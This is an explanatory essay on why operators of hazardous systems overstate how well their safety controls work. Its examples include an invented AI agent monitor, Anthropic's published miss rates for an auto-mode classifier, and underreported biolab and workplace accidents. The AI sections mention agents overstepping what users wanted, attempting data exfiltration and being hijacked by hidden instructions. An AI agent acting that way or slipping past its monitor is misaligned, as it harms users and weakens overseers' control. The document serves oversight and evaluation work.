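# Why operators overstate how well their safety controls work, and how outsiders can check

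## Safety controls, claims about them, and what counts as overstating

A safety control is a measure meant to prevent, contain or detect harm, such as a sealed laboratory, a malware detector or a monitor of an AI system's behaviour. The organisation that runs a control usually also tests it, counts its failures and reports how well it works. Biological laboratories, security companies, hospitals, carmakers and AI developers all work this way. A regulator or customer therefore has to judge the control largely on evidence from the party that gains most from a good result.

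Suppose an AI developer announces that its monitor catches 99% of harmful actions by its AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. This example is invented, but companies do publish similar figures. What would a reader need to know before believing the claim?

A developer's claim about how many of its agents' harmful actions a monitor catches can leave many questions unanswered. Who decided which actions counted as harmful, and how did they find the ones the monitor missed? Did the agents attempt these actions in real work, or did someone write them for a test? How many tests did the developer run, with how many trials in each, and did it publish all of them? Which version of the monitor did it test, and does that version cover every agent the company runs? How often does it stop harmless actions?

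The developer in this case is an operator, an organisation that runs a hazardous or sensitive system and its safeguards. The reader is an outsider, anyone who must judge the safeguards without running them, such as a regulator, customer, investor, auditor or member of the public. The 99% figure is an effectiveness claim, a statement of how well a safety control works. Claims without numbers, such as "our containment is robust", also count. The monitor would normally be one part of an AI control protocol, meaning the monitoring, restrictions and human review that a developer places around an AI system so that it cannot do serious harm even if it tries.

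An operator overstates a safety control's effectiveness when it claims more than its own evidence supports, even if the claim is true and no one meant to mislead. A developer that claims 99% effectiveness based on a guess has overstated, even if the guess is correct. If a developer instead measured 99% in careful tests and learned a year later that the real figure was 95%, its original claim was not an overstatement, but repeating it after that would be.

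### Five ways to claim too much

The monitor claim could be too strong in at least five ways:

- It is false. The developer's own tests show the monitor catching 90%.
- It reports only the favourable tests. The developer ran six and published the best.
- It rests on a weak test. The harmful actions were so blatant that almost any monitor would have caught them.
- It is out of date. The developer measured 99% last year and has since switched to more capable agents.
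- It covers less than it seems to. The monitor watches the agents that write code, and the company also runs agents that handle email and payments.

A simple fact-check would catch only a false figure. In the other four cases, the developer can point to a real test in which the monitor caught 99%, so an outsider who asks whether the figure was measured will get a truthful yes.

Real claims can combine several of these faults. Workado, which sells software for telling AI-written text from human writing, advertised its detector as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with Workado and cited independent testing that put accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%, about the same as a coin toss. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) alleges that the detector fell short because its model could accurately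 classify only academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy. If that is right, the 98% figure was false for the text customers cared about because the detector covered less than the advertisement implied.

Tesla's figures for its driver-assistance software raise a different suspicion, that they rest on a flattering comparison. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) and based partly on Reuters reporting, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal allege that Tesla compared crashes in its own fleet in which airbags deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Towing is the broader category and includes many milder crashes, so the comparison makes other drivers look worse. The senators add that federal data on airbag crashes was available. These are allegations, but they show how an operator could produce an impressive ratio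 without misreporting any crashes.

An overstated claim does not show what the developer intended. The invented developer lies if it knows that its tests gave 90%. It is careless if nobody checked whether last year's figure was still accurate before putting it on the website. It makes an honest error if its engineers tested with reasonable care but misread the results, perhaps because a labelling mistake hid some of the misses. An outsider who sees only the published number can rarely tell which of these happened, which is a good reason to judge the claim before the motive.

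The Workado case proceeded in much that way. The FTC alleged that the company's accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked support for it at the time. Lack of support does not depend on anyone's state of mind. The FTC's final order requires evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any future claim about how well such a product works. Workado must also post a description of that evidence within a day of making the claim. That is a fair minimum for claims about the 99% monitor as well.

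### One control, several catch rates

A single percentage doesn't show how much a safety control's measured performance depends on the test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures for auto mode, a control in its coding agent, Claude Code. Auto mode replaces user approval of each step with an AI classifier that checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

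| What the test used | Result |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what a user wanted | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out | 5.7% missed |
| 1,053 sessions with a clearly dangerous command planted in each | 11% missed |
| Artificial attacks built to find the classifier's weak points | 7% missed |
| 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions | none succeeded |

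Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for the same version of the control on real oversteps and on artificial data leaks. The control missed three times as large a share of the real oversteps as of the artificial leaks. There were only 52 real cases, so even if they were a fair sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An operator who wanted a flattering number could easily have chosen the large artificial test over the small realistic one.

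The other rows come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which covers a later version. The clean result against hijacking supports a claim about the model and the control together, but the test could hardly have shown what the control adds. When the same evaluation tried the attacks on Anthropic's latest models without such a control, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to stop.

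Catch rates also mean little without the rate of false alarms, since a monitor that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic measured both rates for the two stages of auto mode's classifier. The quick first filter missed 6.6% of real oversteps and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Either setting might be sensible, but a company that quoted the miss rate of the first and the false-alarm rate of the second would be overstating the classifier's performance, because neither setting achieves both.

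Figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's post of August 7, 2026 compared its product with a rival from OpenAI, using the versions available on July 17, three weeks earlier. Anthropic says in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version the week before the post, which could change the results.

Anthropic printed the unflattering numbers next to the flattering ones and warned readers not to take the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, so publishing this spread was not an overstatement. It would be an overstatement to quote one row of the table without describing the test.

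### How accidents drop out of the record

Operators also support their claims with track records, such as few accidents over many years of operation. These records count incidents, which are events in which a control failed or harm occurred. Some operators also log near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Underreporting is the gap between the incidents that happened and those in a given record, so its size depends on the record. A laboratory's own logbook will usually list more incidents than a public database.

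Manheim's *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices* (2021) distinguishes three ways in which laboratory accidents go uncounted. Nobody may notice the accident, or a worker may notice it and not report it. The third is that the worker reports it but the report stays private, either because the institution does not pass it on or because a regulator receives it and does not publish it.

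The losses at each stage of reporting multiply. In a purely illustrative example with 100 accidents, staff notice 80% and report 60% of those inside the institution. The institution sends 35% of the internal reports to someone outside, and half of those eventually become public.

100 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.50 = 8.4

The count falls from 100 to 80, 48, about 17 and finally about 8. None of these losses requires a conspiracy. A workforce that notices four accidents in five is doing fairly well, and the 35% is plausible given that 63% of the biosafety officers in Manheim's survey said that reports do not usually leave their institution. Real losses would vary with the severity of the accident, since a serious accident is harder to miss or hide than a trivial one. The 8 that surface are therefore unlikely to be a representative sample of the 100.

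American hospitals offer a real example of a similar chain, because inspectors there began with a list of harm events they had identified independently. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the inspector general of the US health department, found that hospitals' own systems had missed about half of them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the 266 events were absent from the hospitals' systems and another 16% were unclear. A companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, covers 94 events that the hospitals did capture. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body. They reported 5 of the 15 and voluntarily reported 7 others, for a total of 12 out of 94.

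Some of the missing events in the hospital study fall between "not noticed" and "not reported". For 46% of the missing events, according to Fierce Healthcare, staff had not considered what happened to be harm. Whoever defines an "incident", or a "harmful action" in the monitor claim, largely decides how many are counted.

An operator can be unaware of a serious accident until someone else reports it. In March 2024 a Ford running the company's hands-free driving system hit a stationary car in Philadelphia at about 72 miles an hour, and two people died. Ford learned of the crash a month later, when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contacted the company, according to the board. It had learned of another fatal crash, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks after it happened, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for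 Automated Driving Systems*. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) notes that the data Ford collected from its cars did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off.

Tesla collects more data but still has gaps. It mostly receives crash data when airbags or similar devices fire, and airbags fire in only 18% of crashes reported to the police, according to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

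### Why a low count proves little

Suppose one laboratory has 100 accidents and the leaky chain above, so the public sees 8. Another has 40 accidents but is more diligent, and each of the four steps passes on 90% of the accidents that reach it, so the public sees 26. On the public record, the second laboratory looks three times as dangerous, though it had fewer than half as many accidents. If the first laboratory bought better alarms and noticed every accident, its public count would rise from about 8 to between 10 and 11, even though its safety had not changed.

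Even a count of zero publicly known accidents is weak evidence that none happened. If each accident has an 8.4% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, there is about a 42% chance that none of ten accidents will become public.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires makers to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA warns that a maker with advanced data links may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. The published counts are also not adjusted for how many vehicles each company has on the road or how far they travel. A low count can therefore reflect a safe system, a small fleet or a maker that receives little data from its cars.

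Compulsory reporting helps, but it does not show how many incidents go unreported. Canada requires licensed laboratories to report incidents, and its inspectors compare each laboratory's internal log with the reports the regulator received. This comparison can reveal accidents that a laboratory recorded but did not report, but not accidents that nobody recorded. The overview *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* says the programme has not been able to establish the extent of under-reporting.

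This difficulty is greater for the AI monitor, because the monitor may also be the developer's main way of noticing failures. Suppose the agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions in a year. The monitor catches 700, and staff happen to discover 7 of the other 300 by other routes. The developer's records now contain 707 harmful actions, 700 of them caught by the monitor, which gives a catch rate of 99% when the real rate is 70%. Everyone involved may have counted honestly, but no one could find the other 293 from the log. Finding them requires a way of looking for harmful actions that does not rely on the monitor.

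## Why operators gain from overstating, and when they do it without meaning to

The developer in the last example has little reason to look for the 293 harmful actions missing from its log, because finding them would cut its measured catch rate from 99% to 70%. Its customers could guess this. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, customers' suspicion is enough to make sellers reveal everything they know, but those conditions rarely hold for safety controls.

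### Why hiding bad news should not pay

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that can hold 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a careful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer presumes that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and might as well state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot falsify them.

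Suppose three AI developers have monitors that catch 90%, 70% and 50% of harmful actions. Each has measured its own rate and can prove it at no cost. Customers know the three rates but not which developer has which, and they pay more when they expect a higher rate. If all three developers stay silent, customers expect the average, 70%, from each. That underrates the best developer, so it publishes its 90%. Customers now expect 60% from the other two, so the developer with 70% publishes as well. Customers can then infer that the silent developer's rate is 50%.

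Real people are more trusting than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the theory on 324 people in a laboratory game. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another player, who then guessed it. The guesser earned more for accuracy, and the other player earned more when the guess was high. In theory, everyone with a 2 or more should reveal it. Players revealed a 4 or 5 about 95% of the time but a 2 only 44.5% of the time. Over the whole experiment, hiding a 2 was more profitable than showing it, because guessers tended to overestimate hidden numbers.

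Players' behaviour settled into the pattern the theory predicts only when they learned the true number after every round. In one version without that feedback, players later saw statistics on how often others had hidden each number, but their behaviour still didn't settle into that pattern. People who judge a laboratory or an AI monitor rarely get such quick feedback, and may learn what an operator left out only after an accident years later.

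### When outsiders cannot tell what an operator knows

Even perfectly logical customers can overrate an operator that stays silent. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers keep quiet about facts whose release would not hurt the business. He argues that they do so because investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

Imagine many developers, a third of them at each of the three catch rates. Half of each group has never run a proper test and has no way to prove that. The developers that measured 90% or 70% still publish. Those that measured 50% stay silent, and customers cannot tell them from the untested developers, whose monitors catch 70% on average. There are three untested developers for each one hiding a bad result, so customers should expect this from a silent developer:

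(3 × 70% + 1 × 50%) ÷ 4 = 65%

The developers with bad results gain 15 percentage points by saying nothing, while the untested ones lose 5 even though they are hiding nothing. Hiding bad results also gets safer as testing gets rarer, because "we haven't measured that" becomes more believable. Some operators may even avoid measuring. Jin and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which sellers choose not to collect data on quality because customers might later demand to see it.

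Outsiders face the same difficulty when they don't know how many tests an operator has run. Milgrom considers a buyer who has time to look at only a few of the salesman's results. The salesman shows the best ones, and a wary buyer assumes none of the others is better than the worst one shown. If a developer publishes two of its six tests, with results of 99% and 96%, readers should assume the other four came out at 96% or lower, but they can do this only if they know there were six. Milgrom acknowledges that his main proof assumes, in effect, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

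### When nobody can check the claim

Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our containment is robust" is closer to the doctor's boast. A customer without access to the tests can't check a precise catch rate either, even though it sounds more like the diamond's weight.

If nobody can check, all three developers can claim 90%, so customers learn nothing from the claim. Suppose customers will pay $1 for each percentage point they expect, and the 90%, 70% and 50% monitors cost $85, $65 and $45 to provide. Customers expect the average of 70% and offer $70. The developer with the best monitor, which was the first to speak up when proof was free, would lose money at that price and is now the first to withdraw. The average then falls to 60% and the offer to $60, so the developer with the 70% monitor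 withdraws too. Customers are left with the worst monitor, at $50.

Economists call this the lemons problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on markets in which buyers cannot judge quality. The security researchers Ross Anderson and Bruce Schneier have applied it to security products, because buyers can seldom tell a strong product from a weak one. An AI developer has the same incentive, since a better control costs more and brings in no more money, but it would be more likely to skimp on its monitor than to withdraw it.

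Warranties are one possible solution. If a carmaker pays for breakdowns, a buyer doesn't need to judge how well the car is built, and a maker that refuses to pay gives buyers reason to doubt its cars. Grossman was surprised that warranties were not more common, noting that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the seller of a burglar alarm. A warranty works only if the customer can see the failure and the seller can afford to pay for it. A customer who never learns that a monitor missed a data leak will not make a claim, and a serious laboratory accident could cost more than the laboratory is worth.

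### When owning up pays

Regulators can also punish operators for hiding failures. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out when people who have caused harm will report it themselves. In their model, a person reports if

cost of reporting ≤ chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

Suppose an operator's control has failed. The operator would lose 10 units by disclosing the failure, counting fines, lost customers and embarrassment, and 40 if caught concealing it. Concealing it is the better bet for the operator if the chance of discovery is below 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. If the loss from disclosure falls to 4, the threshold falls to 10%. Raising the loss for getting caught to 100 instead would have the same effect.

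A regulator can therefore discourage concealment by detecting more failures, punishing concealment more heavily, or treating operators more leniently when they report failures. Failures are difficult to detect when the operator keeps the only record of them. Inspections also deter less if inspectors overlook failures. If an operator has a 30% chance of being inspected and inspectors find half of all concealed failures, a concealed failure has only a 15% chance of being discovered.

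Heavier penalties can make up for weak detection, but only to a point. If disclosure costs an operator 10 and the chance of discovery is 1%, the penalty for getting caught would have to reach 1,000 before disclosure made sense. Kaplow and Shavell cap the penalty in their model and suggest interpreting the cap as the offender's total wealth.

Leniency has limits too, because a regulator can reduce the fine but not the harm from bad publicity. If lost customers account for 7 of the 10 that disclosure costs, waiving the fine entirely still leaves a threshold of 17.5%. Too much leniency also weakens the reason to prevent failures. With a 20% chance of discovery, concealing a failure costs the operator 8 on average. If disclosure costs slightly less than 8, the operator will report and still try almost as hard to avoid failures. If disclosure costs 4, the operator will report, but each failure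 costs it half as much. Kaplow and Shavell suggest setting the penalty for reporting equal to the expected penalty for silence, or just below it. They observe that actual reductions for self-reporting are often modest, even when punishment is far from certain.

The operator also knows better than the regulator which failures are likely to come out. A regulator might discover a quarter of all failures, but an operator can see that a leak witnessed by thirty people is riskier to hide than one recorded in a single log file. Voluntary reports will therefore overrepresent failures that would have surfaced anyway.

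### Silence inside the organisation

The model treats the operator as a single person who knows about the failure. In a real organisation, someone lower down has to report it first, and that person may have more to lose than the company. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* lists reasons earlier researchers found for not reporting injuries, including fear of reprisal, managers who ignored previous reports, and a belief that pain is a normal part of the job. In one study of the US Army, soldiers did not report 49% of their injuries to medical staff. The most common reasons were worry about their careers and a wish to avoid formal restrictions on their duties.

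Managers can have their own reasons to prefer a low injury count. *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) describes construction programmes that reward workers or their supervisors for better safety records, and others that punish workers for getting hurt. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated from a 2010 survey that 22% of American manufacturers had incentive programmes based on injury rates and almost 70% had systems for disciplining unsafe behaviour. A team can earn a bonus for a month without injuries by working safely or by not reporting a sprained wrist.

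Lawyers may also advise silence, since a written account of a failure can become evidence in a lawsuit. Jin and colleagues mention a model in which a drug company says nothing about possible health risks because it fears litigation. But Grossman warns that a company worried about being sued for leaving something out may disclose so much that buyers can no longer pick out what matters.

In 2008, Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti compared injury reporting in organisations with different safety climates, roughly how seriously staff believe their employer takes safety. According to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, 81% of the injuries that should have been reported went unreported in organisations with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% in those with a positive one. With a gap that wide, a more dangerous workplace can easily report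 fewer injuries than a safer one, as in the earlier example of the two laboratories.

Later research has produced less consistent results. Probst (2015), in *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement*, studied 1,238 employees in 33 organisations and found that supervisors' enforcement of safety rules predicted underreporting more consistently than safety climate did. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a 2023 review of 20 studies, found that between 20% and 91% of workers who were injured or ill had not reported it, and that the link between underreporting and safety climate varied across studies.

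*Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (2026) also found this link. Each standard-deviation improvement in safety climate was associated with a 23% lower prevalence of underreporting. Underreporting was also 56% more common among nurses who were unsure of the reporting procedure or didn't know it. These correlations don't prove that a better climate or clearer instructions would reduce underreporting. They suggest that fear is only part of the reason for it, and that some nurses don't report because they don't know how.

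### Overstating by accident

The head of such an organisation can overstate how well its controls work and sincerely believe it. In the guessing game, many players who were shrewd about hiding their own numbers were naive about what other players' silence meant. A chief executive could likewise be careful about which figures reach customers and still assume that an empty incident log means there were no incidents.

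Engineers have a similar problem with tests, because they can only test for failures that someone has thought of. Suppose a team lists every kind of harmful action it can imagine, and its monitor catches 95% of them. If 30% of the actions that agents really attempt are of kinds nobody listed, and the monitor catches 40% of those, its true catch rate is

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 40% = 78.5%

The team cannot learn the 30% from its own list. The problem is worse if the people who built the monitor also wrote the tests, since they will probably overlook the same things in both. In Anthropic's results, auto mode missed real oversteps three times as often as artificial data leaks. This is consistent with the problem, although the two tests also covered different behaviour.

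An operator can also inflate a figure by choosing which of several valid results to report. Suppose a monitor's true catch rate is 90% and a team tries six test designs with 100 harmful actions each. Even if all six designs are equally good, the highest score will average about 94% through luck alone. A team that reports this score because it sincerely believes the highest-scoring design is the most realistic will overstate the catch rate by about 4 points without meaning to.

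Tests and counts also become less informative once people try to improve the results, a tendency often called Goodhart's law. If a team fixes every miss and reruns the same test, its score will rise even if the monitor is no better at catching anything else.

The same may have happened with injury statistics in American construction. Welch, Dong and colleagues report that the rate of injuries causing lost working time fell by as much as 92% at the largest construction employers between 1988 and 1999. But between 1990 and 2000, the rate of cases in which an injured person worked with restrictions rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per 100 full-time workers, and deaths among construction workers remained high. An employer can turn a lost-time injury into a restricted-work case by giving the injured person a desk job. In Massachusetts, at least 14% of construction employers had misclassified workers as independent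 contractors, whose injuries employers did not have to record. Some of the 92% fall is probably real progress, but it is impossible to tell how much from the lost-time rate alone.

### Reasons not to assume the worst

Treating every silent operator as guilty would be a mistake. In the example with untested developers, only one silent developer in four had a bad result to hide. Kaplow and Shavell also give innocent reasons for failing to report. A company may not know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance, or may underestimate the penalty for staying silent.

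Low injury counts can also reflect real safety. Resourceful Finance Pro's *Insurers to OSHA* quotes an insurer who denied that American employers underreport injuries widely or on purpose. He said his clients' injury claims above $475,000 ran 59% below actuarial estimates. He was defending incentive programmes against criticism from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, and his figure leaves out the minor injuries that are easiest to hide. But injuries that expensive are hard to conceal, so the figure is some evidence that his clients' workplaces were safer.

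Operators also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) considers information whose release would lower a company's future earnings. A company can have good reason to keep such information private even when it reflects well on the product. Secrecy about safety controls can also serve the public, because a developer that published every harmful action its monitor had missed would help anyone who wanted to misuse its agents. A laboratory has similar reasons not to publish its alarm layout.

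That argument justifies much less secrecy than operators might like. A developer can usually publish how many tests it ran, when it ran them, which agents they covered and what share of harmful actions the monitor missed, without explaining how to get past the monitor. It can show the sensitive details to an inspector in confidence. If it also withholds the miss rate, it should be able to explain how an attacker could use that number.

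## How laboratory accidents drop out of the record

Operators have reasons to hide accidents, and workers have reasons not to mention them. Researchers have measured how many accidents in biological laboratories go unrecorded. These laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that do not usually make healthy adults ill, and level 2 is for those that infect people through cuts, swallowing or contact with the eyes and mouth. Level 3 is for microbes that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, and level 4 is for the most dangerous, such as Ebola virus.

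### From the worker to the institution

Some accidents never enter the record because nobody notices them. A worker who breathes in bacteria, for example, may feel nothing for weeks. Willemarck, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues (2015), in *Laboratory-Acquired Infections in Belgium (2007-2012)*, asked about infections caught in Belgian laboratories. In 60% of cases, nobody could say how the infection had happened. The figure was 78% for airborne microbes and 95% for those that infect the gut, but only about 30% for those carried in blood, which often enter through a needle jab or a cut that the worker notices at once.

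The researchers ran two anonymous surveys. One went to biosafety officers, prevention officers and occupational doctors at 206 institutions, and people at 119 of them replied. The other went to 873 staff at 26 institutions, chosen because they handled microbes that often infect laboratory workers, and 417 replied. After removing likely duplicates, the researchers counted between 75 and 94 infections in five years. Scientific journals had published three Belgian cases since 2000.

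Staff reported 68 infections. Safety personnel reported only 26, although their survey covered far more institutions, including 25 of the 26 in the staff survey. Some of the gap may come from staff blaming the laboratory for illnesses they caught elsewhere, since respondents said that only about 45% of the infections had a proven link to work. But no two safety personnel from the same institution mentioned the same infection, even though they answered the same questions.

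Staff voluntarily reported about 65% of laboratory accidents and irregularities. When they didn't report one, the most common reason was that it had not seemed serious enough (66%), while fear or shame played a part in 29% of cases. Staff may not be good judges of what is serious. When the researchers asked them to describe the riskiest thing they did at work, only 13% mentioned the microbe, the activity and how an infection could spread, though the question did not ask for all three.

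In *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*, Lessa, Succi and da Silva (2025) asked staff at a Brazilian institute that breeds laboratory animals about accidents between 2014 and 2019, then looked for each one in the institute's accident files. Thirteen of the 29 accidents were missing. The workers thought only 11 had gone unreported, so in two cases they apparently believed a report existed that the researchers could not find.

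The files were also misleading about which accidents were common. Workers described five scratches from animals, and none was on file. Cuts and falls made up a large share of the official records, probably because they more often need medical treatment. A scratch from an animal can transmit disease, so the accidents that matter most for infection may be among the easiest to leave out. The study is small (53 of 134 workers took part) and also counts burns and crushed fingers. It covers only accidents that people remembered up to six years later, so the true gap between accidents and records could be larger.

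Manheim's 2020 survey of 60 biosafety officers, most of them apparently in the United States, helps explain why accidents go unreported. Of those surveyed, 82% thought workers understood that reporting protected their own safety, but 82% also thought workers had reasons not to report. Among the 49 officers who saw such reasons, 59% named loss of funding, 51% named fear of losing a job, and 51% named the difficulty of reporting. An institution could fix that last problem without changing how workers feel about blame.

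One officer guessed that staff at their institution reported far fewer than 5% of near misses, but perhaps more than 95% of those involving the most dangerous microbes. If that pattern is common, a laboratory can record its worst accidents well but record almost none of the smaller ones that might have warned of them.

Manheim estimates his survey's response rate at about 8.7%. He suspects that officers at the laxest laboratories were the least likely to respond, which would make the results too favourable, but officers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Nobody responded for a level 4 laboratory. The survey also records what officers believe about workers, so the Belgian and Brazilian studies are better evidence of how many accidents go unrecorded.

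### From the institution to the regulator

Most of the accident reports that workers file stay inside the institution. Manheim found that 63% of officers said reports do not usually leave the institution, and that only 34% of officers responsible for level 3 laboratories sent any to a national agency. This is often legal, because many accidents fall outside the reporting rules.

A Belgian royal decree required employers to notify the labour ministry of any accident that might have released a microbe capable of causing serious illness. Willemarck and colleagues found that the ministry had never received such a notification from a laboratory. Only about 40% of the safety personnel knew of the decree, but this was only part of the explanation, because four institutions that did know of it had seen infections and not reported them.

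The researchers also searched the national register of occupational diseases and found only two of the 75 to 94 infections. Even if just 45% of 75 infections came from laboratory work, the register held only about 6% of those. But the register exists to recognise claims for occupational disease, so someone who recovered after a week of diarrhoea had little reason to appear in it.

A case at Texas A&M University shows how long an institution can keep a serious infection from its regulator. On February 9, 2006, a researcher there helped clean a chamber used for experiments with airborne *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a sometimes severe fever. She was an expert on tuberculosis and had no training in *Brucella*. According to GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), she wore a respirator and loose-fitting glasses, which would have been adequate for tuberculosis, but the bacteria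 probably entered through her eyes.

Nobody noticed the exposure at the time, and inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had no way of knowing about it when they made a routine visit 13 days later. Elsewhere in the same testimony, GAO dates the inspection to April, by which time the researcher may already have been ill. She developed symptoms more than six weeks after the accident, and her doctor thought she had flu. She eventually remembered the chamber, and a state laboratory confirmed the infection on April 16.

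*Brucella* was a "select agent", one of the microbes and toxins that US law controls because they could pose a severe threat to the public. The university therefore had to report the infection at once and file a form within seven days, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site, but it did neither. It also failed to report that several other workers had raised antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, which suggested they had been exposed to it.

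In November 2006, GAO staff visited the university and met all the key officials who knew about the incidents. The staff asked whether any worker had come into contact with a select agent, but the officials mentioned none of the incidents.

The Sunshine Project, a non-profit group in Austin that monitored biodefence research, learned of the infection by filing public-records requests. Texas A&M released the e-mails on April 10, 2007, almost a year after the diagnosis. On June 30 the CDC ordered the university to stop all work with select agents, and in late July it sent 18 investigators. They found three missing vials, unauthorised experiments and at least seven cases in which people without approval had access to select agents, according to *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), an article from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. GAO notes that the earlier routine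 inspection had missed both the infection and the unauthorised experiments.

The university proposed a fine of $10,000 in September 2007, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*, but in 2008 it agreed to pay $1 million. Most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000. A government spokesman quoted in CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* put the maximum at $500,000 for each of more than a dozen violations, or over $6 million. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the official record of penalties, notes that parties to such settlements denied liability.

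A $1 million fine might persuade other universities to report accidents, but only if they expect unreported ones to be discovered. In this case, neither a routine inspection nor a direct question from congressional auditors had uncovered what the university left unreported. It came to light only because a campaign group requested documents and the university, as a public body, had to hand them over.

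Part of the dispute was about what counted as an accident. University officials said they had believed they needed to report only confirmed illnesses. After the scandal they began reporting raised antibodies as well, then stopped, arguing that an exposure should count only once the worker had symptoms. They had some reason for doubt, because one of the workers with raised antibodies had recently arrived from a laboratory in China where the bacterium was present, and another claimed to have been exposed to it many years earlier. CDC officials still believed the exposures had happened at Texas A&M.

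The university's definition would have excluded many cases. Only about half of people infected with *C. burnetii* show signs of illness, so even an honest laboratory that waited for symptoms would miss roughly half of its infections. It would also miss every exposure that did not cause infection.

### From the regulator to the public

Even documented accidents can be hard for the public to find. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) identifies 71 publicly known accidents and deliberate releases involving microbes that could serve as weapons or that need similar precautions. The cases came from government reports, documents that the Sunshine Project had obtained, news stories and academic papers.

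These sources overlapped surprisingly little. Many accidents that the Sunshine Project had uncovered were missing from the select agent programme's reports to Congress for the same years, as were several American accidents that had become public elsewhere. One author's detailed study of fatal laboratory infections mentioned events that appeared in none of the main lists. A 2019 review of papers in PubMed, the main database of medical research, found just three of the 71. A later section on incident reporting explains how overlaps between lists can help estimate how many accidents all of them missed.

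By a count of the entries in Manheim and Lewis's table, 28 of the 71 events date from 2003 to 2006, four years out of more than forty. The Sunshine Project's requests for documents covered those same years. Research on dangerous microbes also expanded quickly after the anthrax letters of 2001, so there may well have been more accidents. But it would be rash to conclude from the table that laboratories became safer after 2006, because the Sunshine Project later closed.

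Secrecy can delay a count by decades. Manheim and Lewis cite a review of medical records from the American biological weapons programme, published long after the programme had ended, which found 423 infections between 1943 and 1969. They call their own list of accidents a generous underestimate, meaning that the real number is certainly higher.

The American reports to Congress also contained so little detail that Manheim and Lewis often could not tell where or when an accident happened. An outsider who reads that a worker at an unnamed laboratory caught brucellosis cannot check the account or compare it with a news story, and may count the same accident twice.

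The reporting rules leave further gaps. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a level 3 laboratory does not have to report a spill to the select agent programme if it happened inside a safety cabinet or the worker wore full protective equipment, including a powered respirator. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, requires reports of all spills, but only for microbes containing recombinant DNA, meaning DNA that scientists have combined in a laboratory. The Bulletin's author considers the first rule more sensible, since the equipment has prevented any exposure. But that rule also excludes from the programme's count near misses in which one control failed and another worked, which could reveal a weak control.

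Canada's reporting rules are broader. Laboratories there need a licence to work with microbes of moderate risk or above, including common ones such as *Salmonella*, and must report any possible exposure without delay. The laboratory then investigates and files a follow-up report, after which officials confirm the exposure or rule it out. The rules still exclude some work, such as tests on uncultured patient samples.

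This broader definition counts far more people. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, studied 1,058 people affected by incidents between 2016 and 2024, and 96.6% of them did not develop an infection. A country that counted only infections would have recorded about 36 of them.

### More accidents or better reporting?

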